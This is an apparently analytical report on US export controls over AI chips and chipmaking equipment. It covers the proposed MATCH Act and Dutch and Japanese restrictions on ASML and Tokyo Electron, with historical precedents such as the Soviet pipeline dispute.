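Rented chips are the biggest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. Most are in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies can use recent Nvidia chips they couldn't import. ChinaTalk doubted the companies could train large models on chips so far away. But Chinese developers seem to think the chips matter. According to 정, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects that losing access to foreign data centres would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

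Chinese companies may soon find it harder to get round the export controls by renting computing power abroad. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to stop this. Foreign data centres need permission before renting a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, and existing operators have until February 2027 to get it or stop.

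Close to half of China's AI compute is American-designed chips that Chinese developers smuggle or rent. Stopping this doesn't require a decision in The Hague or Tokyo, and the governments best placed to help the US do it are those of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. This supports the view that the US could widen its lead considerably on its own authority, at least for now. The supplier states matter more for what China will be able to make in a few years.

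*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, gives rough estimates of that shift by comparing the compute in the US with the compute available to Chinese companies. If the US firmly enforced its rules on renting and smuggling and stopped licensing the H200, the American advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By 2030, the advantage would depend mostly on Chinese chip production, ranging from seventeenfold if production grew slowly to fivefold if it grew quickly. Rhodium also says that if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the US can accept them only if China slows down too.

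### What would settle the dispute

If China were making chips in volume with its own EUV machines before 2030, the strongest single reason for needing Dutch consent would be gone. A prototype or a government announcement wouldn't be enough to show this, because the hard part is running such machines day and night at a good yield. Better evidence would be a Chinese processor on sale in large numbers, with circuits too fine to print economically with DUV, from a factory that ASML has never supplied with EUV. Independent laboratories could check the circuits by cutting the chip open.

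Memory should provide an earlier test. Once the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory has run out, Huawei's 2027 output will show how much the company depended on South Korea. If Huawei makes at least a million AI chips that year with high-bandwidth memory that teardowns trace to CXMT, Epoch AI has underestimated Chinese industry. If Huawei cuts production, or maintains it mainly by using slower memory, it depends on South Korean memory as heavily as it appears to.

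Chinese chipmakers' equipment purchases would also help show whether they still depend on allied suppliers. CXMT and SMIC could expand quickly and remain dependent if they did so with Japanese coaters and Dutch scanners. If China were self-sufficient, their output would keep rising while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to China fell, and the machines already in place would keep working without foreign parts.

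## Whether American law can bind allied firms

Chinese chipmakers still need machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. If the US government could stop those companies from selling to China whether or not their own governments agreed, a US-led slowdown wouldn't need allied consent. Through its regulations, the US government already claims authority over many goods made abroad, and a bill before Congress would extend that claim to nearly every chipmaking machine.

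### When a Dutch machine falls under American law

An immersion DUV machine that ASML builds in Veldhoven and sells to SMIC has lenses from Zeiss in Germany and a laser light source from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. The laser is an American export while it is on its way to Europe, so the US government can require a licence for it.

Once ASML has built the laser into a machine, the de minimis rule applies, under which the US claims authority over a foreign product only if enough of its value is American. Officials add up the value of the American parts that would need a licence if shipped to China on their own, then divide by the price of the whole machine. The usual threshold for China is 25%. If a machine sells for $70 million and contains $10 million of such parts, the American share is 14%, and ASML needs only a Dutch licence.

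The US government can lower the threshold for particular goods. In October 2023 it set it at zero for some immersion DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country controlled those machines itself. At zero, the laser alone can bring the whole machine under American law.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a company makes a product, regardless of the share of American parts. The rule dates from 1959 and now has several versions for different goods and buyers. Each version sets one condition on the product and another on its destination or user. A product can meet the first condition by coming directly from American technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does.

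ASML's designs are mostly its own, but its machines contain ordinary chips that control motors and sensors, and foundries make nearly all such chips with some American tools. Under a version of the rule from December 2024, one of these chips is enough for many kinds of chipmaking machine to meet the product condition, and shipping the machine to China meets the other condition. This version exempts machines shipped from the Netherlands. Without that exemption, ASML would need an American licence as well as a Dutch one.

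### Why foreign companies comply

American customs officers can't stop shipments inside an allied country such as the Netherlands, so the US government relies on what a company would lose by defying it. It can issue a denial order, which forbids others to supply the company with anything that falls under American export rules. In April 2018 it issued one against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that used American chips. ZTE stopped most of its operations within a month. The US lifted the order in July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board.

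ASML would also have a lot to lose. The light sources for its EUV machines come from San Diego, some of its software comes from a Californian subsidiary, and Intel and Micron are among its customers. Banks have reason to be careful too, because American rules forbid anyone from financing or servicing a product they know was exported illegally. Executives who wilfully break the rules face up to 20 years in an American prison, which could make business travel risky.

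US export controls apply to Americans who work for allied firms. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China, wherever they live. ASML responded within days by telling its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, though its Dutch staff could continue.

ASML could in time escape some of this leverage by buying the lasers for its Chinese DUV orders from Gigaphoton, in Japan, instead of Cymer. It has no comparable second source for EUV light, though withholding EUV parts would also hurt American AI companies.

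Few companies have tested American enforcement. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives with factories in Asia, kept selling to Huawei for about a year after the US extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cover such sales. Its two competitors, one of them Japan's Toshiba, had stopped. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

### The Huawei rule and the exemption for allies

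The Huawei rule is the best evidence that the US can compel a foreign company. In May 2019 the US put Huawei on the Entity List, which cut it off from American suppliers. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips, because they contained too little American content to reach the 25% threshold for US export controls. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign foundries made with American equipment. In August it added chips that other companies had designed. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September, four months after the May 2020 change.

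TSMC gave up Huawei, its second-largest customer, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. But it couldn't run its factories without American tools, and other customers quickly took Huawei's place, so its revenue still grew by a quarter in 2020. Taiwan's government had little wish to defend Huawei and didn't object. The rule therefore worked under conditions that favoured compliance.

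ASML might find it easier to comply now than a few years ago. Its sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), and AI demand drove much of the growth. Other customers would probably buy some of the machines that Chinese factories wanted, but they couldn't replace the income from servicing machines in China, since that work exists only where the machines are.

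In December 2024 the US wrote a similar rule for chipmaking machines but exempted those shipped from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list. The exemption depends on where a machine ships from, so ASM International, a Dutch company, can't use it for the deposition tools it builds in Singapore.

After months of negotiation, the Commerce Department gave the exemption to countries that it trusted to run adequate controls themselves. In July 2024 American officials told allies that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese companies, and in September the Dutch government took over the licensing of two more DUV models. The exemption left both governments in charge of their own exports and meant that the US didn't have to find out whether ASML and Tokyo Electron would obey an order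 that their governments opposed.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues introduced on 13 April, would end this arrangement for any ally whose controls were weaker than American ones. Its main requirement is that allies refuse to send the most important chipmaking machines anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. The other main requirement is that they refuse to supply or service a much wider range of equipment at listed Chinese factories.

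The first group includes all machines that already need a licence, all immersion DUV machines, and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked memory. Officials can add any machine that Chinese companies can't make well enough, or in large enough numbers to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets. The listed factories include all those that belong to Huawei, the Chinese foundry Hua Hong, and Chinese toolmakers. Any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips also counts.

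The bill defines servicing very broadly, to include installation, repair, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether given in person or online. ASML therefore couldn't avoid a ban by having an engineer in Veldhoven help a Chinese colleague over a video call.

The bill's definition of covered goods is broader still. It includes any foreign machine that has American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. That probably covers every modern chipmaking machine, so ASML couldn't escape the bill by replacing Cymer's lasers.

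Once the bill becomes law, the Commerce and State Departments must start negotiating immediately and have 60 days to list the machines and factories. Within 150 days of enactment, they must certify, for each supplier country, either that it has adopted matching controls or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would harm national security. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking verifiable steps.

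If they certify that diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself. It could require an American licence for ASML's machines and refuse to grant it. Or it could restrict the parts, for example by letting Cymer's lasers leave San Diego only if ASML promised not to put them in machines for China. With the second method, the department would claim less authority, since the laser is an American product, but the method works only for parts that ASML can't easily buy elsewhere.

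The Senate text leaves a reluctant administration some room to avoid a confrontation. Officials who were still negotiating on day 150 couldn't truthfully certify success or failure, and the bill has no penalty for missing the deadline. They could also accept weaker Dutch rules as having the "same practical effect" as American ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), is stricter about certification. Unless officials certify that every supplier country has complied, they must extend American controls to those that haven't.

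In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the House bill, offered a softer version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give allies more time and replace outright refusal with a presumption of denial, under which officials normally refuse a licence but can make exceptions.

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House bill as introduced | Proposed House amendment, June 2026 |
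|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match the controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for machines | Refuse | Refuse | Normally refuse |
| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The amendment is tougher in one respect. When the US extended its controls to a country, the Commerce Department would have to write to the chief executives of that country's toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for violations. The letters would make it hard for executives to claim later that they did not know the rules.

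### The defence bill and the allied response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April, by 36 votes to 8 according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that endorses the bill, says in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) that the bill aims to close the gap between American and allied controls.

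Supporters also have a commercial reason to close that gap, since foreign toolmakers can take Chinese orders that American ones must refuse. Both bills call for a "level global playing field", and the June amendment would bar officials from using the extension in ways that harm American companies' technological leadership over allied ones. Dutch officials can reasonably suspect that the bill is partly about market share.

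Supporters of the MATCH Act want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill in July while the Senate version stalled, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reports. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed the MATCH Act that month among three chip bills due to go into the Senate version. The others are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced American AI chips, and the Chip Security Act. American Compass publicly urged congressional leaders to keep all three.

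Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the leaders needed, and that Bloomberg expected the text of the defence bill within days.

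As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that Congress aims to hold its final vote on the defence bill before the holiday recess. Negotiators could still weaken the Act or remove it from the bill. If it became law on 31 December with the Senate's timetable, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. Under the June timetable, they would have until late August, or late October with the extension.

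The Dutch government has tried hard to stop the MATCH Act. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and wants to keep deciding on licences case by case. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June. On 26 November he told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and that ASML might not be able to do business in China at all. He also said the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

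Sjoerdsma's immediate priority was to get the MATCH Act out of the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an obvious interest in the dispute, but its account of what he told parliament matches Dutch press reports. The next day, ten Dutch MPs proposed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach beyond the United States.

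葉 reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has since said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. A senior European official said the White House had responded to EU complaints by calling the bill Congress's own initiative. This may only have been a way to avoid an argument, but it suggests that the people who would have to enforce the law aren't its strongest supporters.

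Japan faces the same deadline, and 葉 names Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon as exposed. Public opposition has come mainly from The Hague and Brussels. Japanese toolmakers might dislike the bill less if it treated their American competitors the same way, but they would still lose sales in China.

Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, which would be most of what ASML sells in China. JPMorgan expects a 10% cut in ASML's 2028 revenue, according to 葉. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. Any of these losses would hurt ASML, but it could survive. Its net profit more than doubled to €5 billion in the third quarter.

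Some people in the Netherlands want protective measures at the European level, not just protests, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The EU could try to use two laws. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists, and the EU could add the MATCH Act to that list. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to restrict trade and investment with a country that uses economic pressure to change European policy.

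The blocking statute has a poor record. The EU added the 2018 Iran sanctions to the statute's list, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it had more to fear from losing access to American banks than from a European penalty. The Anti-Coercion Instrument could hurt the US more, but a qualified majority of EU governments would have to agree that coercion had occurred, which takes months. China has also objected to the bill. Its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

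### CoCom and the Soviet gas pipeline

During the Cold War, the US and its allies ran joint export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and any other member could object.

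CoCom had no treaty and couldn't punish anyone. Each member government wrote CoCom's control lists into its own law and enforced them itself. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end American aid to countries that allowed strategic exports to the Soviet bloc, but presidents repeatedly granted exceptions. The MATCH Act limits presidents' discretion by allowing only one extension, but a president who wants to avoid a quarrel could still be lenient about what counts as matching controls.

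The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is a dispute in the early 1980s over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. West European companies had contracts to help the Soviet Union build it. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline, but the European companies kept working. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. Several of these licensees were building turbines to General Electric designs, so the US was claiming authority over European goods because they used American technology, much as it does today.

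European governments ordered their companies to defy the ban. In August the British government used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from complying, and the French government ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver compressors it had built for the pipeline. A ship left Le Havre with three of them on 26 August. The US responded with denial orders against Dresser France and then against other companies.

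In September the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver listening devices for oil and gas surveys. Sensor had refused because the devices were bound for the Soviet Union. The court held that international law gave the US no authority over the sale. A Chinese chipmaker might try the same argument against ASML, although contracts today probably excuse a supplier that can't get an export licence.

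Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November, 148 days after extending them. He presented this as the result of an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet bloc, but the French government denied being part of one. The US had threatened companies that could no longer comply without breaking their own countries' laws, and punishing them further would have damaged NATO when relations with the Soviet Union were tense. Gas from the pipeline reached Western Europe in 1984.

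### Toshiba and Kongsberg

American pressure worked much better five years later. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom's rules banned the sale, so the exporters described the machines as simpler models in their licence applications. A former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in late 1985.

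When the story became public in 1987, American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92–5 to ban imports from the companies. The law passed in 1988 was much milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and restricted government purchases from its parent, with many exceptions.

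By then the Japanese government had barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, and hired more licensing staff. Japanese courts convicted two of the company's managers, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway also tightened its controls.

The two disputes ended differently mainly because of what the allied governments had already agreed to. Japan and Norway had accepted the ban on advanced milling machines, and exporters had lied to evade it. The US was asking both governments to enforce their own laws, which they could do without giving up any authority. In the pipeline dispute, no CoCom rule covered the project as a whole, and European governments wanted the gas. The MATCH Act resembles the pipeline sanctions because the Dutch government objects both to the ban and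 to Washington's claim to impose it.

The pipeline comparison is imperfect. In 1982 European companies stood to gain a few large contracts, and their countries a supply of gas. Dutch companies earn money from China every year, but the Netherlands doesn't need anything from a Chinese chip factory as badly as Europe wanted that gas, so it is a little easier for the Dutch government to give way.

American power over foreign companies has also grown since 1982. The pipeline contractors could finish much of the work with parts they already had, while ASML needs a steady supply of parts from San Diego. Banks now check customers against American lists automatically. But the US badly needs ASML's machines, whereas it didn't need the pipeline turbines. Its allies against the Soviet Union also traded little with that country, while allied toolmakers now sell a great deal to China.

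### How long compulsion could last

The US can probably compel ASML to obey an export ban once. TSMC gave up Huawei's business within months of the 2020 rule, and Total left Iran even though the French government wanted European companies to stay. ASML depends on American parts and earns about four-fifths of its revenue outside China, so it would very likely stop shipping the banned machines unless the Dutch government forbade it to comply. A Dutch order like the French one in 1982 would make the outcome much harder to predict.

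Repeatedly forcing foreign companies to follow American rules gives them a reason to avoid American parts. In 1999 the US put commercial satellites under its strict arms-export rules, and the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them. But American parts proved hard to avoid, and the company gave up the product in 2013, after an American supplier turned out to have mislabelled some components. By then Congress had decided to loosen the rules, partly because American manufacturers were losing business.

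ASML would face a similar choice. It couldn't easily escape American law, because its machines would still contain chips made with American tools. But if it bought more of its DUV lasers from Gigaphoton, the US would have fewer parts to withhold.

A threat can work without these drawbacks if the allied government can present the result as its own decision. That may be what happened in 2024, when the Dutch government took over more DUV licensing and then received its exemption, although the timing doesn't prove that the threat was the reason. The MATCH Act makes the threat more public. This could make it more believable, but a minister who has told parliament that the Netherlands won't take orders will find it harder to adopt the same rules a few months later.

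A threat with a deadline also gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, a risk noted in the bill. ASML can make about 130 immersion DUV machines a year, according to James. At that pace it could deliver about 53 in 150 days and 85 in 240, and Chinese buyers would presumably offer good prices. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC already have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore achieve little at first.

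A servicing ban should have more effect, but it would work slowly. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall 12 to 18 months after ASML's maintenance ended. If the US imposed a ban in late August 2027, the damage would begin between August 2028 and February 2029. A one-year slowdown that started at the same time would be over, or nearly over, before the ban had much effect on China. The ban could matter a great deal in a three-year slowdown, but American officials would have to keep ASML's engineers and parts out of those factories the whole time, probably without much help from Dutch inspectors.

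Nobody knows whether American law can bind an allied firm when its own government objects, because the US and Dutch governments haven't yet had an open conflict over an ASML machine that one would let the company sell and the other wouldn't. Such a conflict could come in 2027 if the MATCH Act passes and the Dutch government refuses to match it. ASML reports its sales by country, so outsiders would soon see whether new machines had stopped arriving in China. If sales and servicing fell to almost nothing and stayed there for a year or more while the Dutch government still objected, the US would have shown that it can sustain a ban by itself. If they recovered after a few quarters, or the US granted ASML exceptions to protect the American chip supply, compulsion would have worked only briefly. If the Dutch government tightened its rules just before the deadline, the threat would have been enough,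 but the US would still depend on Dutch officials to enforce those rules.

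## How far the Netherlands and Japan have restricted chipmaking machines

The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and both the Netherlands and Japan have required export licences for many other advanced machines since 2023. As far as the public record shows, neither government has withdrawn any of these controls. But they usually acted months after the US, and Chinese factories used the time to buy a lot of equipment.

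### Dutch licences

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China. The machines already needed a licence, so the government did not have to write a new rule. It issued no public order, and the date comes from *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. American officials had pressed for the refusal, but the US did not put broad controls on its own chipmaking machines until three years later.

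The US imposed those controls on 7 October 2022. They covered 11 kinds of machine that were used only for advanced chips and that no foreign company could replace at the time. According to CSIS, the US moved first because Chinese companies were buying as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show allies that it would accept burdens itself. The danger was that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would develop substitutes. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

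American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington in late January 2023. The White House confirmed the talks but wouldn't say whether they had produced a deal, according to The Diplomat (2023). Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they still had details to settle. CSIS's sources said the understanding covered advanced lithography machines and a promise not to sell China replacements for the American machines it could no longer buy. A source told The New York Times that it included at least some DUV machines (*Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*). The governments published no text, so outsiders can't check whether the later rules cover everything they agreed to.

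The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament about the new export controls on 8 March 2023. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) gives 30 June as the publication date and 1 September as the start date. From then on, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its best immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. It could still ship some until the end of the year under licences it already had. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked one of them.

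Reinette Klever, who became trade minister in July 2024, added two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to the Dutch licensing requirement on 7 September. The US already required licences to send these models to advanced Chinese factories, so the change partly moved the decision from Washington to The Hague. But the Dutch requirement covers every destination outside the EU, so Dutch officials now review each sale to any Chinese factory, whether or not it is advanced. They decide case by case, "so this is not an export ban", the Dutch government wrote in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

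On 1 April 2025 the Dutch government began requiring licences to export certain measuring and inspection tools. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* reports that this affected only a few companies, including ASML and ASM International.

### Japan's 23 items

Japan's trade ministry opened a consultation on 31 March 2023, issued its new rules on 23 May and put them into force on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment. Eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

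At least five of the 23 items are for use with EUV, such as the thin films that keep dust off an EUV pattern and the machines that make those films. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so these five mostly hinder China's attempts to develop its own. The 2023 list covers coaters only if they are designed for EUV. This is a big omission, because Chinese factories need a lot of DUV coaters and the list still allows them to buy those.

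Japan's rules don't mention China. They require a licence for every destination, but exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. For China and about 160 others, they need individual licences. NTD's *Japan Tightens Chipmaking Equipment Exports Amid US-China Tech Spat* quotes the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, as saying "We don't have one specific country in mind". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*, he also denied that Japan was coordinating with the US, a denial that is hard to reconcile with the January talks.

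One reason for the neutral wording is legal. Japan justifies its export controls by the risk that the goods will be used for weapons, and its lists describe goods by their specifications. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, thinks the ministry deliberately left China out so that the justification would rest on this risk and not on which country was buying. Another reason is diplomatic. CSIS thought all three governments were keeping quiet about their understanding to make Chinese retaliation less likely, and a rule that names no country serves the same purpose. It also lets the ministry treat China more strictly or more leniently through individual licences, without changing the published rules.

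Japan has since added to its controls. Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions* reports that in February 2025 Japan put 42 more organisations on a list of foreign buyers that exporters must treat with caution, bringing the number of Chinese organisations on it to about 110. On 28 May 2025 Japan extended the controls to another group of advanced chip and quantum computing products, including machines that draw the master patterns for lithography. From 9 October 2025 exporters had to check who would use ordinary chips and inspection equipment, and for what, even when the products weren't on the control list. On 14 February 2026 Japan closed a loophole for equipment containing FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure for different tasks.

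Hamamoto's company sells software for complying with these rules, which gives it a reason to stress how often they change. But Hamamoto cites the government orders by number and found no further change to the controlled semiconductor items by 6 November 2026. The ministry was consulting on a new package of changes, which included renaming a type of oscilloscope.

### What China kept buying

In March 2023, ASML told investors that it didn't expect the first Dutch rules to materially affect its finances (*Statement regarding additional export controls*). It said much the same about the September 2024 rules, which it called a "technical change" (The Jordan Times, *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*). China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024.

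| Year | China's share of ASML's revenue | China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue (year starting in April) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | About a quarter |
| 2023 | 26% | 44% |
| 2024 | 36% | About two-fifths |
| 2025 | About a third (machines only) | 34% |
| 2026 | About 20% (ASML's forecast) | Not yet known |

Most of these figures come from the companies' own accounts. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) dates China's 44% share of Tokyo Electron's sales to 2024, but the company's 2024 financial year ran from April 2023 to March 2024. The share therefore peaked in the financial year that Japan's rules took effect.

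Stockpiling is part of the explanation. Japan gave 114 days' public notice of its 2023 rules and the Netherlands 177, and buyers used the time to stock up. The Washington Times (2023) reported in March that Chinese chip companies were already stockpiling Japanese supplies. The Dutch government gave only a day's notice of its September 2024 rules, but buyers had already seen the American restrictions on the same two models and could guess that Dutch ones would follow. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero.

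Several toolmakers told congressional investigators that customers outside China had cut spending in 2023, so the toolmakers filled Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. The cuts elsewhere would have raised China's share of sales that year even if China had bought no more than before.

The recent fall in China's share of ASML's sales is misleading for a similar reason. ASML earned about €10.2 billion from China in 2024. If its sales total €40 billion this year and China's share is 20%, as the company expects according to Quell, Chinese customers will spend €8 billion. That is about a fifth less than in 2024. China's share has fallen further, by nearly half, because AI has increased demand everywhere else.

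Allen thinks the controls changed which machines China bought but probably didn't change the total. Chinese factories bought fewer advanced machines and more machines for older chips, while the advanced machines went to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe. This is better for a US-led slowdown than one would guess from the sales figures, because the advanced machines matter most for AI. But SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors with DUV machines, and ASML's sales of those to China grew the most.

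### The House Select Committee's study of toolmakers

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) has the most detailed evidence on these sales. Over 11 months, investigators from both parties collected sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which together have 80–85% of the world market. They converted the figures to dollars at fixed rates and compared financial years, which start and end at different times depending on the company. They took the companies' numbers as accurate and didn't look for illegal sales.

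The five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39% of their revenue and 66% more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total.

The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on any of three US government lists. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of goods and services to companies then on a list, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion. The three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million. Between 2022 and 2024 the American total fell by 56%, while the Dutch and Japanese companies' combined total more than tripled. It looks as if foreign companies accepted orders that American ones turned down, which joint controls were supposed to prevent.

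The committee wants a near-total ban on selling China machines that handle the largest wafers, but some of its figures overstate the problem. Part of the tripling in sales to restricted companies comes from additions to the restriction lists. The US listed the memory maker YMTC and the foundry PXW in December 2022. If Tokyo Electron had sold YMTC the same amount every year, those sales would have counted as restricted in 2023 but not for most of 2022. The committee also used a fixed list from February 2025, which avoids this problem, and found that sales by four of the five toolmakers to the companies on it more than doubled. Sales therefore did grow, but probably less than threefold.

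The term "restricted" is also broad, because one of the three lists limits investment in Chinese companies but not sales to them. The lists don't generally bind Dutch or Japanese exporters, and the committee doesn't accuse either company of breaking any law.

A footnote contradicts the main American finding. The text gives a 56% fall in American sales to companies that were restricted at the time, but the footnote gives a 16% rise. The text is probably right, because it also puts these sales at 3.4% of the American toolmakers' revenue in 2022 and 1.5% in 2024, a 56% fall if their total revenue stayed about the same.

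The committee's lithography figures count machines. China took 59% of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but provided only 36% of revenue, because EUV machines cost far more and none went to China. China's share of immersion machines was 70%, or about 90 machines if ASML sells 130 a year. American Compass repeats this figure as 70% of ASML's "DUV sales", without explaining that it counts units and leaves out the simpler "dry" DUV machines.

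American officials were also more lenient than a comparison of toolmakers implies. Two companies submitted 262 licence applications for exports to SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and the Commerce Department approved 149 of them. The committee says the approved machines were very likely for older chips. Many of the Dutch and Japanese sales may also have been for older chips, but the study doesn't break down the $38 billion by which chips the machines can make.

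Its boldest claim is that without these suppliers Chinese production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt". Sales data can't show that, because Chinese factories would keep the machines they already have, and the servicing ban discussed in the previous section would take a year or more to reduce their yields.

### How late the allied rules came

The table shows the number of days between when the US announced each rule and when the nearest Dutch or Japanese equivalent took effect. The rules match only loosely because the three countries make different machines. Japan's May 2025 package, for example, also covered quantum computers.

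| US rule | Allied rule | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Japan's 23 items | 23 July 2023 | 289 days |
| 7 October 2022 | Dutch controls on the best immersion DUV machines | 1 September 2023 | 329 days |
| 17 October 2023 | Dutch controls on two older immersion models | 7 September 2024 | 326 days |
| 2 December 2024 | Dutch controls on measuring and inspection tools | 1 April 2025 | 120 days |
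| 2 December 2024 | Japan's second group of products | 28 May 2025 | 177 days |

The first three delays average more than ten months, and the last two average about five. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the later Dutch rules were narrower, so they were probably easier to write.

After the 2022 US rule, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands took 112 days to reach an understanding. Japan's controls took effect 177 days after the understanding and the Dutch controls 217 days after it. Most of the wait was for drafting, consultation and notice to companies, and even an ally that fully agreed with the US would need time for these steps. The Dutch government cut the notice to one day in September 2024, and it could probably save several months by drafting rules in advance.

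The 326-day delay did less harm than the others, because American law already covered sales of those two models to advanced Chinese factories. But any Chinese factory that claimed to make older chips could keep buying those machines, and many did.

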